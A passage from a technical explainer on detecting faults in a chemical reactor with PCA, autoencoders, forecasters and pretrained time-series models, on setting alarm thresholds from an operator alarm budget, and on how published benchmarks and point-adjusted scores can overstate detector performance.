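SPE = (z₁ − ẑ₁)² + (z₂ − ẑ₂)² + … + (zₙ − ẑₙ)²

For example, the reactor's feed rate and the opening of its cooling valve might have a correlation of 0.9, because more feed gives off more heat and the controller opens the valve in response. Two readings give two components. In the first, feed and valve opening rise together, with a variance of 1.9. In the second, one rises as the other falls, with a variance of only 0.1.

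At (+1.5, +1.5) the feed is high and the valve is well open. The whole departure from average lies along the first component, where the squared score is 4.5, so T² is 4.5 ÷ 1.9, or about 2.4. At (+1.5, −1.5) the feed is just as high, but the valve is further closed than usual. The squared score of 4.5 now lies along the second component, so T² is 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45. If data from normal operation follow a Gaussian distribution, T² exceeds 13.8 in only one sample in a thousand. Neither the feed reading nor the valve reading would attract attention alone, since about 13% of normal readings lie at least that far from average. Together they could mean that the thermometer reads low, and that the controller is closing the valve on a vessel that is hotter than measured.

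If the engineer keeps only the first component, T² for the mismatched pair falls to zero, and the SPE reveals the mismatch instead. It is 4.5, against an average of 0.1 in normal operation. For the pair (+15, +15), which is far from normal but in the usual proportion, the SPE is zero and T² is 237. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) therefore recommends using the two together.

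In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) apply the same formulas to a simulated reactor and distillation column. Their PCA model has 42 inputs and keeps 23 components, which account for 95.6% of the variance. Eight of the inputs are controller outputs, which matter because a controller can hide a fault. For example, as the cooling surfaces foul, the controller holds the temperature at 120 °C and only the valve position changes. The normal-distribution formula gave a 99% limit for T² of 42.1, but the 99th percentile of the training data was 67.9. The monitor would therefore have flagged more than 1% of the training samples at the formula's limit, so the figure of 13.8 above also needs checking against real data before anyone relies on it.

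PCA takes very little computation. Calculating 23 scores from 42 inputs takes 966 multiplications, and rebuilding the readings takes another 966. Any control-room computer can do that every 30 seconds.

To name the sensors responsible, engineers split the SPE into its terms. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) assigns the fault to the sensor with the largest contribution, (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)². This can mislead, because a fault in one sensor also affects the contributions of others. For the feed and valve at (+1.5, −1.5), each contributes 2.25, so the contributions show that the two disagree but not which one is wrong. A third related reading helps. If three thermometers that normally agree have standardised values of (0, 0, +3), and the model keeps one component, the rebuilt values are (1, 1, 1) and the contributions are 1, 1 and 4. The faulty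 thermometer has the largest contribution, though the two healthy ones account for a third of the SPE.

In this basic form, PCA scores each row separately and ignores the order of the rows, so it cannot detect an oscillation that stays within the normal range and keeps the usual proportions, or a sensor stuck at a value consistent with the other readings. It also assumes straight-line relationships. If the reactor normally runs at either half or full production, the point midway between them lies close to the mean and scores as very normal, although the plant never runs there. Kernel PCA, a version for curved relationships, can reduce this problem, but it has more settings to choose and is harder to explain.

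### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that squeezes the readings through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild them. Training on normal data adjusts the network until the rebuilt readings match the originals closely. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, averaged over the *n* inputs:

L = [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²] ÷ n

This is the SPE divided by *n*, computed with a network instead of principal components. The network can fit nonlinear relationships between readings, and if its input is a window of readings, it can also learn how they change over time.

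The method depends on the network rebuilding abnormal data badly, but Bouman and Heskes (2025) show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that it may rebuild them well. They prove that PCA and linear autoencoders can perfectly rebuild some points no matter how far they are from the normal data. Their example for a simple non-linear network has two readings that are always equal, so the normal data lie on a diagonal line. The network extends this line indefinitely, so a point on the line far beyond the data gets a score of zero. The pair (+15, +15) in the PCA example is the same failure, but an autoencoder has no T² to detect it. In experiments with more complicated data, Bouman and Heskes found similar areas where the network rebuilt abnormal points almost perfectly.

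The practical solution is to keep the reactor's ordinary alarms, because a point far along the diagonal usually has at least one reading past a fixed limit.

Small autoencoders need little memory and compute. Wen and Chen (2026) trained one on simulated aircraft engines in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* It occupied 13.8 kilobytes and took about 0.3 milliseconds per window on a graphics card. As with PCA, engineers can rank sensors by their share of the reconstruction error, but the error also spreads to healthy sensors.

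### Forecasters

A forecaster predicts the next readings from recent ones. A recurrent network processes a window one step at a time and carries a running summary forward. A transformer compares all the moments in the window with one another and learns which of them matter for the prediction. In either case the monitor waits for the real reading, *y*, subtracts the forecast, *ŷ*, and divides by the typical error, *s*, to get a scaled residual:

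r = (y − ŷ) ÷ s

If the model forecasts a reactor temperature of 120.2 °C and the thermometer reads 121.7 °C, the residual is 1.5 °C. If the typical error *s* is 0.4 °C, the residual is 3.75 times *s*. If forecasts are usually wrong by 1 °C during a feed change, the same residual would be unremarkable during one. The engineer should measure *s* on normal data that the model did not train on, because errors on the training data are usually smaller.

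A prediction interval expresses the same comparison as a range. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of readings should fall within 1.96 typical errors of the forecast, here between 119.4 and 121.0 °C. Some models predict the edges of the range directly as quantiles, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles, between which 90% of readings should fall. These models can widen the interval when the process is hard to predict. A wider interval reduces false alarms during feed changes, but a fault that begins during one may go unnoticed.

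Models that forecast a sensor's readings from its own recent past can barely detect slow faults. Over four weeks of fouling, the reactor's cooling valve might open from 50% to 70%, an average of about 0.00025 percentage points per reading over 80,640 readings. Each forecast starts from the latest position, so the residual never grows. A model that predicts the valve opening from the feed rate and the water temperature doesn't use the valve's past positions, so its residual would reach 20 percentage points.

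Each sensor has its own residual, but the sensor with the largest residual is not always the faulty one. If the feed meter sticks, the model also forecasts the wrong temperature, and the largest residual may come from a working thermometer. Training a forecaster takes more computation and tuning than fitting PCA, though running a small one takes little computation.

Forecasts can also help estimate how long the operator has before the plant reaches a limit. Vyas and Mercangöz divide the distance to the limit by the current rate of change. If the reactor is at 123 °C and warming by 2 °C a minute, it would reach its 140 °C trip in 8.5 minutes. They treat this estimate as a short-term indicator, not a validated prediction. In a real runaway the rate increases, so the reactor would trip sooner.

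### Pretrained time-series models

All of the models so far need training data from the plant they will monitor. A pretrained time-series model, or foundation model, has already learned from a large collection of series in many fields. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains that such a model can forecast an unfamiliar series from its recent history without any new fitting, which is called zero-shot forecasting. A plant with hundreds of machines could therefore avoid building a separate model for each one. The three families in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025), Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai, all give probabilities with their forecasts, so an engineer can get prediction intervals directly.

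Recent forecasting models do fairly well on industrial data. *IND-Eval* (Haugland, Gulin and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 187 tasks from nine sources, including oil wells, a microgrid and tablet production, and compared their errors with those of a simple rule that repeats the value from one cycle earlier. On average, TimesFM-3's error was 0.71 times the rule's, Chronos-2's was 0.76 times and TiRex-2's was 0.78 times. The source of the data mattered more than the choice of model. TimesFM-3's error was 0.35 times the rule's on a metro train's air-supply unit but 0.92 times on offshore drilling.

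Forecasting models with good average accuracy can still have basic weaknesses. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang et al., 2026) tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on simple artificial series with obvious continuations. The forecasts tended to drift back towards the historical average and to underestimate exponential growth. If the reactor runs away, a forecast that lags behind the temperature produces a large residual, which helps detection, but it would also overestimate how much time the operator has left.

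The models also made poor use of sensors whose readings give early warning of changes at another sensor. On the Delaware River, a rise in water level takes about 14 hours to travel between two gauges. Adding the upstream gauge's readings cut the error of a small linear model, with 840 parameters, by 24%, but cut that of Chronos-2 by only 6%. Their final errors were almost equal because Chronos-2 had forecast better without those readings. In a chemical plant, where a change in feed affects the temperature minutes later, much of the useful information is in relationships like this. Further training on such examples improved Chronos-2, so its design does not prevent it from learning these relationships, but training on all the test patterns together brought only small gains.

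Forecasting models used without retraining are worse at detecting faults than at forecasting. Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, applied TimesFM to 51 channels of data from a water-treatment plant. The forecast error jumped when an anomaly began and again when it ended, but fell almost to zero in between. Once the recent history consisted entirely of abnormal readings, the model continued them as accurately as normal ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of abnormal samples flagged, was close to zero even with the threshold that best suited the test data.

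Uray and colleagues also tried feeding the model's internal representations to a standard outlier detector. That raised F1 to 0.480, still below the 0.833 from PCA's reconstruction error. PCA's model of normal operation stays fixed, so a lasting fault continues to stand out. They tested only one dataset and an early version of TimesFM, which handled each channel separately. A newer model might do better with related sensors, but better forecasting alone would not solve the problem, because a more accurate model may adapt to the fault even faster. They suggest using the jumps to find when a change began and which sensor changed most sharply.

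Wen and Chen compared pretrained models with small models fitted to each task. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen abnormal sample a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Task | Small fitted model | Pretrained model without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated aircraft engines near failure | 0.957 (autoencoder) | 0.731 (MOMENT) |
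| Recordings of factory pumps | 0.694 (one-class classifier) | 0.550 (MOMENT) |
| Building electricity meters with artificial faults | 0.704 (decision trees) | 0.724 (TimesFM 2.5) |

*AUROC figures from Wen and Chen.*

TimesFM's small lead on the electricity meters disappeared under a measure that gives more weight to false alarms when faults are rare. None of the models there was good at finding stuck readings, flat lines or delayed responses, and a stuck reading is the kind of fault that made the Buncefield alarms useless. MOMENT took 13 milliseconds per window, compared with 0.3 for the autoencoder, and MOMENT's file was about 10,000 times as large. The delay is irrelevant for one reactor with a reading every 30 seconds, but the file size could matter on a small device attached to a pump.

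A pretrained model's output can still be useful for training an anomaly detector. In *ChronosAD*, Khan, Capogrosso and colleagues (2026) passed data through an unchanged Chronos model and trained a second network on its output, using labelled anomalies. The average AUROC across 11 datasets was 0.97, and it fell to 0.79 when they removed Chronos. The labels gave ChronosAD a large advantage over most of the methods it was compared with, which had none, and the reactor has no labelled cooling failures to train on.

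These results favour a small fitted model wherever a plant has a good record of its own. *Position* (2026) also argues that a pretrained model helps when there is no history, but that a light model trained on the series itself can do better once sensor data are flowing. The large model can be retrained on plant data, but Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, found that the gains over small dedicated models were not consistently large enough to justify its size. For a newly installed compressor, a pretrained forecaster could be a stopgap for the first few months, but it could not do most of the diagnosis. In *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand factory machines, forecasting models could attempt only 14% of the question types.

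### Predicting a named failure or the time left

A maintenance crew would find the name of a fault, such as "bearing wear", more useful than a high anomaly score. Supervised learning can provide that name if the plant has enough examples of past failures. An engineer labels each stretch of past data with the fault that was present, and the model learns from these labels to estimate the probability of each fault in new data.

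For remaining life, the labels come from the date of failure. If machine *i* failed at time *Tᵢ*, then its remaining useful life at an earlier time *t* is:

RULᵢ,ₜ = Tᵢ − t

A bearing that failed on day 200 had 30 days left on day 170. The model can predict the number of days left or, more simply, whether the machine will fail within a chosen period. Wen and Chen took the simpler approach and labeled the last 30 operating cycles in their engine data as high risk. Plants with careful maintenance have few such labels, because they replace most parts before failure. For a replaced part, the record shows only that it would have lasted at least until it was replaced.

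The labels must come from a source other than the readings. Alghtus, Gannan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps*, studied a large pump at a petrochemical plant. They labelled a reading as an early warning if it was among the highest 5% for that sensor, and as critical if it passed an engineering limit. No real reading was critical, so they later added artificial critical readings. A random forest, a model that takes the majority vote of many decision trees, classified the real readings with 100% accuracy. But its inputs included the same values that had determined the labels, so it only had to learn the cut-offs. A simple threshold would have classified the readings equally well, and the result does not show that the model can predict a pump failure.

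Supervised models usually need little computing power to run, but collecting trustworthy labels for them takes a lot of work. They cannot identify a type of failure that was missing from their training examples. A classifier may assign a new failure to the nearest familiar fault or to normal operation, so it needs a separate monitor of normal behaviour alongside it. Engineers can estimate how much each sensor influenced a prediction, but a sensor may be influential only because its readings vary with the real cause.

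### Adding physical balances

Some relationships between sensor readings are known before anyone collects data. Material that enters a vessel must leave it, react or accumulate, and energy must balance in the same way. Buncefield lacked a material balance for one tank and one pipe, which would have compared the tank's level with the fuel delivered.

The reactor's energy balance is nearly as simple. At a steady temperature, and leaving aside the heat that the product carries out, the cooling water must remove the heat that the reaction releases:

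heat removed = water flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

For example, the feed should release 300 kW to the cooling water. A flow of 1.2 kg a second, warming from 20 to 80 °C, carries away about 300 kW, which matches the expected heat. If the flow were 1.0 kg a second at the same temperatures, 50 kW would be missing. Either an instrument would be wrong, or about a sixth of the feed would not be reacting and would be building up in the vessel. That build-up is dangerous, and a steady thermometer reading of 120 °C would not reveal it.

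Engineers can combine such equations with a learned model by letting the equations make a first prediction and training the model on what remains:

ŷ = physical prediction + learned correction

The learned part can then be small, because it only has to cover effects such as heat loss on windy days. The equations also hold in conditions that are rare in the records. Werner and colleagues adjusted a physical model of a laboratory distillation plant to match a single experiment and found that it predicted the other experiments well, across different mixtures and operating conditions.

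But their model could not represent foaming or a drifting sensor, because its equations included neither. A balance misses any effect it leaves out and any fault that preserves the totals. For example, an energy balance alone cannot detect a contaminated product if the contamination releases no heat. A learned correction can make detection worse by treating a fault that was present during training as normal. A simple balance takes almost no computation to run, but an engineer who knows the plant has to write and maintain it. A detailed model can also be large. The simulation that Vyas and Mercangöz built for one reactor and one column has 113 variables. The advantage of a balance is that a failure points to a particular vessel and a short list of instruments, which is often more useful to an operator than a ranking of 42 sensors.

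For slow fouling, the first job chosen for the reactor's monitor, a heat balance may be enough. Dividing the heat removed by the temperature difference between the contents and the water shows how easily heat crosses the cooling surface. When the surfaces are clean, the water averages 50 °C and the contents are 70 °C warmer, which gives 4.3 kW per degree. After some months, the water valve has opened further, and 2.0 kg of water a second warms only from 20 to 56 °C. The water still removes 300 kW, but the average temperature difference is now 82 °C, which gives 3.7 kW per degree. An engineer can plot this figure each day and book the cleaning crew when it gets too low. PCA on the remaining sensors could then watch for faults that nobody has written an equation for.

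## Setting the threshold from an alarm budget

The monitor alerts operators only when an anomaly score passes a limit. If the limit is too high, the monitor finds faults late or not at all, and if it is too low, operators have to respond to false alarms. Engineers can choose the limit by working backwards from an alarm budget, the number of false alarms that the control room agrees to accept. The control room should set this budget before anyone tests the monitor, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the one that makes the results look best.

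### From a rate to a workload

The reactor's monitor makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. A false-positive rate of 0.1% therefore means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, uses the same conversion to compare detectors, and leaves each site to decide how many alarms it will tolerate. More monitors also mean more false alarms. If each of Equinor's 700 machines had a monitor that made decisions this often with a 0.1% false-positive rate, the company's engineers would receive about 2,000 false alarms a day.

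The conversion changes when a model scores windows of readings instead of single samples. In Blakely's tests, one recurrent network produced about one score for every 20 samples. At the reactor, 20 readings take ten minutes, so such a model would produce 144 scores a day, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean about one false alarm a week. But if the cooling failed just after one score, the next would arrive ten minutes later, when the trip acts.

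Overlapping windows cause a different problem. A model that rescores the last 60 readings every 30 seconds still makes 2,880 decisions a day, but one bad reading stays in the window for half an hour and can push 60 scores in a row over the limit, which the operator hears as one long alarm. If the model flags 0.1% of normal samples, it flags about 1,050 a year, which could mean 1,050 separate alarms or only about 18. Engineers should therefore count the alarms operators hear as well as the flagged samples.

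### False alarms for each true one

How much operators can trust an alarm depends on how often real faults occur. Suppose the reactor has twelve minor cooling upsets a year, such as a brief loss of pump pressure, and one real loss of cooling per decade. The table assumes that the monitor catches all of these events and that each flagged sample is a separate alarm.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a year | For each minor upset | For each real loss of cooling |
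|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,512 | 876 | 105,120 |
| 0.1% | 1,051 | 88 | 10,512 |
| 0.01% | 105 | 9 | 1,051 |
| 0.001% | 11 | 0.9 | 105 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 0.009 | 1 |

*Illustrative figures.*

At 0.1%, an operator who assumed that every alarm was false would be right 99% of the time. A better model can fix this only by lowering the false-positive rate, because the monitor in the table already catches every fault.

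The last row applies to a monitor that can trip the reactor. To hold spurious trips to one per decade, the false-positive rate must be about one in ten million. (Whether one per decade is acceptable depends on what a spurious trip costs.)

That rate would be easy to reach if the monitor's temperature forecasts had a typical error of 0.4 °C and the errors followed a normal distribution. A limit of 1.3 °C would then flag 0.1% of normal readings, and a limit of 2.1 °C would flag one in ten million. The contents warm by 1 °C per reading after the cooling fails, so the higher limit would delay the alert by only 30 seconds.

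Real errors rarely follow the normal distribution so far from the average. In the simulated plant that Vyas and Mercangöz studied, the formula was already quite inaccurate at the 99% limit. The reactor's records are also too short to check the stricter limit. They cover 20 months, and ten years of normal operation would produce only about one reading beyond that limit.

### Waiting for more evidence

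Requiring several exceedances (readings over the limit) in a row is a simple way to cut false alarms. If samples were independent and each had a 0.1% chance of exceeding the limit, three in a row would occur about 0.001³ × 1,051,200 ≈ 0.001 times a year, or about once in a thousand years.

Neighbouring samples are not independent, however. A feed surge lasts for minutes and a hot afternoon for hours, so whatever pushed one reading over the limit is often still present 30 seconds later. If each exceedance has a 50% chance of being followed by another, three in a row occur 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1,051,200 times a year, or about 260. These fall into about 130 separate runs, because longer runs are counted more than once (a run of four contains two sets of three). The operator would therefore hear about 130 alarms a year, compared with about 530 if a single exceedance were enough. Requiring three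 in a row cuts the alarms by a factor of about four, rather than the factor of a million expected if samples were independent.

Requiring longer runs reduces the number further, but the delay grows:

| Exceedances required in a row | Alarms a year if half continue | Alarms a year if 90% continue | Earliest alert after cooling fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 526 | 105 | 0.5 minutes |
| 3 | 131 | 85 | 1.5 minutes |
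| 7 | 8 | 56 | 3.5 minutes |
| 22 | Almost none | 12 | 11 minutes |

*Illustrative figures, with 0.1% of normal readings over the limit.*

If 90% of exceedances continue into the next reading, the alert has to wait for 22 readings to limit false alarms to one a month, and the reactor trips before then. An engineer can measure this percentage by counting how many exceedances continue in a record of normal operation.

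The delays in the table also apply only if every reading exceeds the limit once the fault begins. In a milder fault, noise might bring one reading in five below it. Seven exceedances in a row would then take about 19 readings on average, or more than nine minutes, because each dip restarts the count.

A counter that goes down by one after a dip, instead of returning to zero, tolerates brief interruptions better. Liu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Chronologically calibrated PCA for wind-turbine SCADA health monitoring*, used one on real wind-turbine records with a reading every ten minutes. The counter rose by one for each flagged reading and fell by one for each unflagged reading. The monitor reported an event when the count reached 72, which takes at least 12 hours. Even with this delay, 4 of the 19 normal cases in the final test produced a false event, and the monitor found only 5 of 18 faults.

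A cumulative sum (CUSUM) also uses the size of each departure. If *r* is the scaled residual (the residual divided by its typical error), the sum *S* after each reading is:

S = max(0, previous S + r − k)

The alarm sounds when *S* passes a limit *h*. The allowance *k* lowers the sum toward zero during normal operation, and engineers usually set it to half the shift they want to detect. For a shift of one typical error, *k* is 0.5. A lasting shift of that size adds about 0.5 to the sum at every reading, while ordinary noise mostly cancels out.

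With independent, normally distributed errors and *h* = 5, this rule gives about three false alarms a day, the same number as a single limit at 0.1%. It detects the shift after about 5 minutes on average, compared with 27 for the single limit. Raising *h* to 9.5 reduces false alarms to about one a month and lengthens the delay to about 10 minutes. A 10-minute delay would be too long for a loss of cooling, but a real loss soon produces residuals several times the typical error, which push the sum past *h* within a few readings.

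Correlated errors weaken this method too, since a hot afternoon can raise the sum just as a fault can. Residuals that are too low need a second sum. If a forecaster has adapted to slow fouling, its residuals stay near zero and the sum does not grow.

Plants should also deal with chattering alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly as a score hovers around its limit. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) attributes them to hardware faults and to missing delays or deadbands. A deadband keeps the alarm on until the score has fallen well below the limit, and is one of the few remedies that do not delay the first warning.

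### Separate limits for each operating regime

A single limit can produce most of its false alarms when operators are busy. Suppose the reactor spends 95% of its time in steady production and 5% in feed changes, which keep operators busy. If one limit falsely flags 0.05% of readings during steady production and 1.05% during feed changes, the overall false alarm rate is 0.1%, but just over half of the false alarms come during feed changes.

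With separate limits, the engineer can allow 0.1% in each regime. This lowers the limit for steady production, so the monitor finds faults sooner there, but it raises the limit for feed changes, so faults that begin during one take longer to find. The monitor also has to identify which regime the plant is in, and any time it spends confirming a change adds to the delay.

Rare operating regimes provide little data for setting a limit. Four six-hour startups a year give 2,880 readings. At an alarm rate of 0.1%, the three highest scores determine the limit, and all three may come from the same startup.

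Liu and colleagues tried separate limits for nine combinations of wind speed and power, but used the general limit for any combination with fewer than 100 readings. The number of faults found rose from 5 to 8 of 18, but false events doubled from 4 to 8. With so few events, they could not show that the separate limits were better overall.

### Conformal limits

Conformal methods set a limit from past scores without assuming a normal distribution. The engineer calculates scores for *n* normal samples that the model did not train on, and sorts them from lowest to highest. For a chosen false-positive rate α, the limit is the score at position *k*:

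k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 999 scores and a rate of 0.1%, *k* is 999, so the limit is the highest score. A new normal score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has one chance in 1,000 of exceeding the limit. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) presents software that uses such limits in place of rules of thumb.

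The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that every order of the old and new scores is equally likely. Scores from a reactor violate this if the old ones come from winter and the new ones from summer. Even when the long-run rate is correct, false alarms can arrive in clusters.

The sample size also restricts the rates that a conformal limit can support. Two months of reactor readings give 172,800 scores, which support a rate no lower than one in 172,801, or about six flagged samples a year. A rate of one in ten million would require about nine and a half years of normal readings, all exchangeable with future readings.

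The false-alarm rate at a real plant can be far from the chosen rate. Liu and colleagues chose a rate of 0.5%, but their monitor flagged an average of 13.5% of the samples in normal cases. The figure was 0.1% at one wind farm, where the monitor found none of the five faults, and 19.4% at another. They warn that correlated readings and changing conditions break the exchangeability assumption, so they do not claim a guaranteed false-alarm rate.

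Keeping the calibration data separate mattered much more than using the conformal formula. An ordinary percentile of the same held-out scores produced the same alerts, because with thousands of scores the formula moves the limit by only about one place in the ranking. When the limit was set from the model's training data, the monitor flagged 58% of normal samples. It also found 13 of the 18 faults, but a monitor that flags more than half of normal samples will find many faults by chance.

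Adaptive methods are designed to follow changing conditions. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that weights past forecast errors and learns the weights as new readings arrive. Its score can be read as a false-alarm rate, so about one normal sample in a thousand should score 0.001 or lower. However, the method may adapt to a slow fault such as fouling as though it were a change of season.

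New normal data is also hard to find. *Context-Aware Online Conformal Anomaly Detection with Prediction-Powered Data Acquisition* (2025) explains that current online methods need a continuous supply of fresh normal samples for recalibration, so someone has to confirm that the plant was healthy. These methods control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, which is closer to what an operator cares about than the false-positive rate. At 88 false alarms for each true one, the false discovery rate is about 99%.

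Blakely also cites *RBC-AD* (Mudasir, Asiri and colleagues, *Connection Science*, 2026), which presents a conformal method with explicit false-alarm control for the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. A simulator can keep conditions constant indefinitely, so a false-alarm limit that holds there still needs checking on a real plant.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

The main guidance on alarm rates covers everything that sounds at an operator's console, and a learned monitor may use only a small part of that total. The IChemE Safety Centre collected these benchmarks from the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682 and the third edition of EEMUA's guide, publication 191:

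| Measure for one operator | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | About 2 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | 20 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | 2.5% or less | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five per ten minutes. The target for the average alarm rate allows an operator about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. Three false alarms a day could therefore take half an hour of an operator's time, and 29 could take nearly five hours.

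One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day. Vendors sometimes quote a looser figure. For example, Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* gives a typical target of under 288 a day, with action required above 432. An average can hide bad periods, so the third edition of the EEMUA guide averages the worst ten minutes of each day over a month, as Nicolson (2014) explains in *EEMUA 191*.

The documents underlying the IChemE Safety Centre's table have changed since the Centre published it. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of publication 191. It has tables for average alarm rates, alarms during upsets, default deadbands and delay timers, and an appendix on fault detection that covers neural networks. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) is the second edition of IEC 62682. The current edition of ISA-18.2 is still ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems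 for the Process Industries* (2016), although ISA has announced work on a third revision. Before adopting its targets, a company should check them against these editions.

Many plants are already far above the targets. HPOG's *Alarm handling* describes a petrochemical plant that averaged one alarm a minute, with nine alarms causing 85% of the activity. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, which cut the rate by 26% but still left more than seven alarms every ten minutes. Operators may respond to such a load by silencing all the alarms, as drillers did before the 2018 blowout at the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma, according to IOGP's *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024).

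A monitor that raises three false alarms a day uses only 2% of the 144. But the same guidance suggests that about 5% of alarms should be high priority, which is about seven a day. If the monitor's alerts were high priority, the false ones alone would use nearly half of those seven. A monitor can also stay well within the total while raising 88 false alarms for each correct one, so its budget has to limit both the number of alerts and the proportion that are false.

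### Setting the reactor's limit

For the reactor, the procedure has four steps. The figures are illustrative.

1. **Fix the budget.** The operators and their supervisor agree to accept one false alarm a week from the monitor. With twelve minor upsets a year, that is about four false alarms for each true one.

2. **Subtract the existing alarms.** The console's log shows an average of 130 alarms a day, which leaves 14 below the target of 144, so one a week fits easily. If the log showed 300 a day, one more a week would hardly change the total, but an operator that busy could miss it. The plant should then repair its noisiest alarms before adding the monitor.

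3. **Choose the limit on held-out normal data.** The engineer runs the complete alarm rule, including any persistence and deadband, on the two months set aside for adjusting the model. The limit goes up until only eight separate alarms remain. The engineer removes periods that the logs confirm as faults but keeps the feed surges and hot days, since the monitor will meet those in service. Eight is a small count, and even if alarms occur at random, the true average could be anywhere from about 3 to 16 in two months. The four test months should then produce about 17 false alarms. If they produce 40, the limit is too low for the budget.

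4. **Check the warning time that remains.** The operator needs 4 minutes to start the standby pump, and the ordinary alarm sounds 5 minutes after the cooling fails. If the limit from step 3 works with seven exceedances in a row, the alert comes after 3.5 minutes and the pump starts at 135 °C, compared with 138 °C for the ordinary alarm. The gain is 1.5 minutes. If the budget requires 22 exceedances, the monitor is useless for this fault, and the plant should install a low-flow alarm instead of loosening the budget.

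Slow fouling allows a much stricter budget. The engineer can average the residual over each day and decide once a day whether to raise an alarm, so one false alarm a year corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. Two held-out months provide only 60 daily averages, too few to set the alarm limit reliably. Until the plant has collected more data, the engineer should treat the limit as provisional and keep the fixed cleaning schedule.

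## Testing the monitor on real plant data

The reactor's four test months should contain about four minor cooling upsets and probably no complete loss of cooling. Four months of data are enough to check the false-alarm rate but not to show which faults the monitor would catch, so an engineer also has to look at results from other plants. Published results are often too optimistic, either because the data were easier than a real plant's or because of how researchers scored the detector.

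### Simulators and testbeds

Chemical companies rarely publish their process data, so in 1993 Downs and Vogel published a model of an imaginary plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, for researchers to use instead. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, and researchers have tested control and fault detection on the model for three decades, according to Muraleedharan, Ferre and colleagues in *Experimental time series data with and without anomalies from a continuous distillation*.

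A shared simulator lets researchers compare methods on identical faults, but these faults are unusually easy to find. In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) point out that the faults are step changes that last for the whole test run. The simulated plant also stays at one operating point under a fairly simple control system. Its sensor noise is roughly 0.1%, compared with 0.5% to 2% on a real pilot plant. Tuning methods on the same few faults inflates the scores further. Hartung and colleagues cite an untrained neural network that scored above 0.93 out of 1 on the simulator.

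Researchers who wanted physical equipment mostly used small testbeds, such as the SWaT water-treatment plant and the WADI water-distribution network. The testbeds' operators deliberately attack them and record the results. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) warns that recordings of cyberattacks and of process faults are not interchangeable. A detector that notices a pump switching off at the wrong moment may still miss a filter that clogs over a month.

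### Credit for a whole event

Most studies report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged samples that are abnormal) with recall (the share of abnormal samples that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Many studies apply a rule called point adjustment, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, before scoring a detector. If the detector flags even one sample during a fault, the rule counts every sample in that fault as detected. The reasoning, as *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains, is that one alert at any point in a fault might be enough for someone to react in time.

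Point adjustment can give a random detector a high score when faults are long. Suppose a test record has 100,000 readings, about 35 days at the reactor's rate, and includes ten faults of 1,000 readings each. A detector ignores the sensors and flags 1% of all readings at random. The chance that it flags nothing during one fault is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, so it almost certainly flags at least one reading in every fault. It flags only about 100 abnormal readings in total, but point adjustment credits it with all 10,000. It also flags about 900 normal readings, so its adjusted precision is about 10,000 ÷ 10,900, or 0.92.

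| Detector | F1, sample by sample | F1 after point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Random, flags 1% of readings | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Finds five of the ten faults, flags 80% of the readings in each, no false alarms | 0.57 | 0.67 |

*Illustrative figures.*

The random detector gets the higher adjusted score, although it would interrupt the reactor's operators with about 29 false alarms a day. Random scores also beat leading methods on most of the real benchmark datasets that Kim and colleagues tried, according to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024). *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) derives the same overestimate from the definitions of precision and recall.

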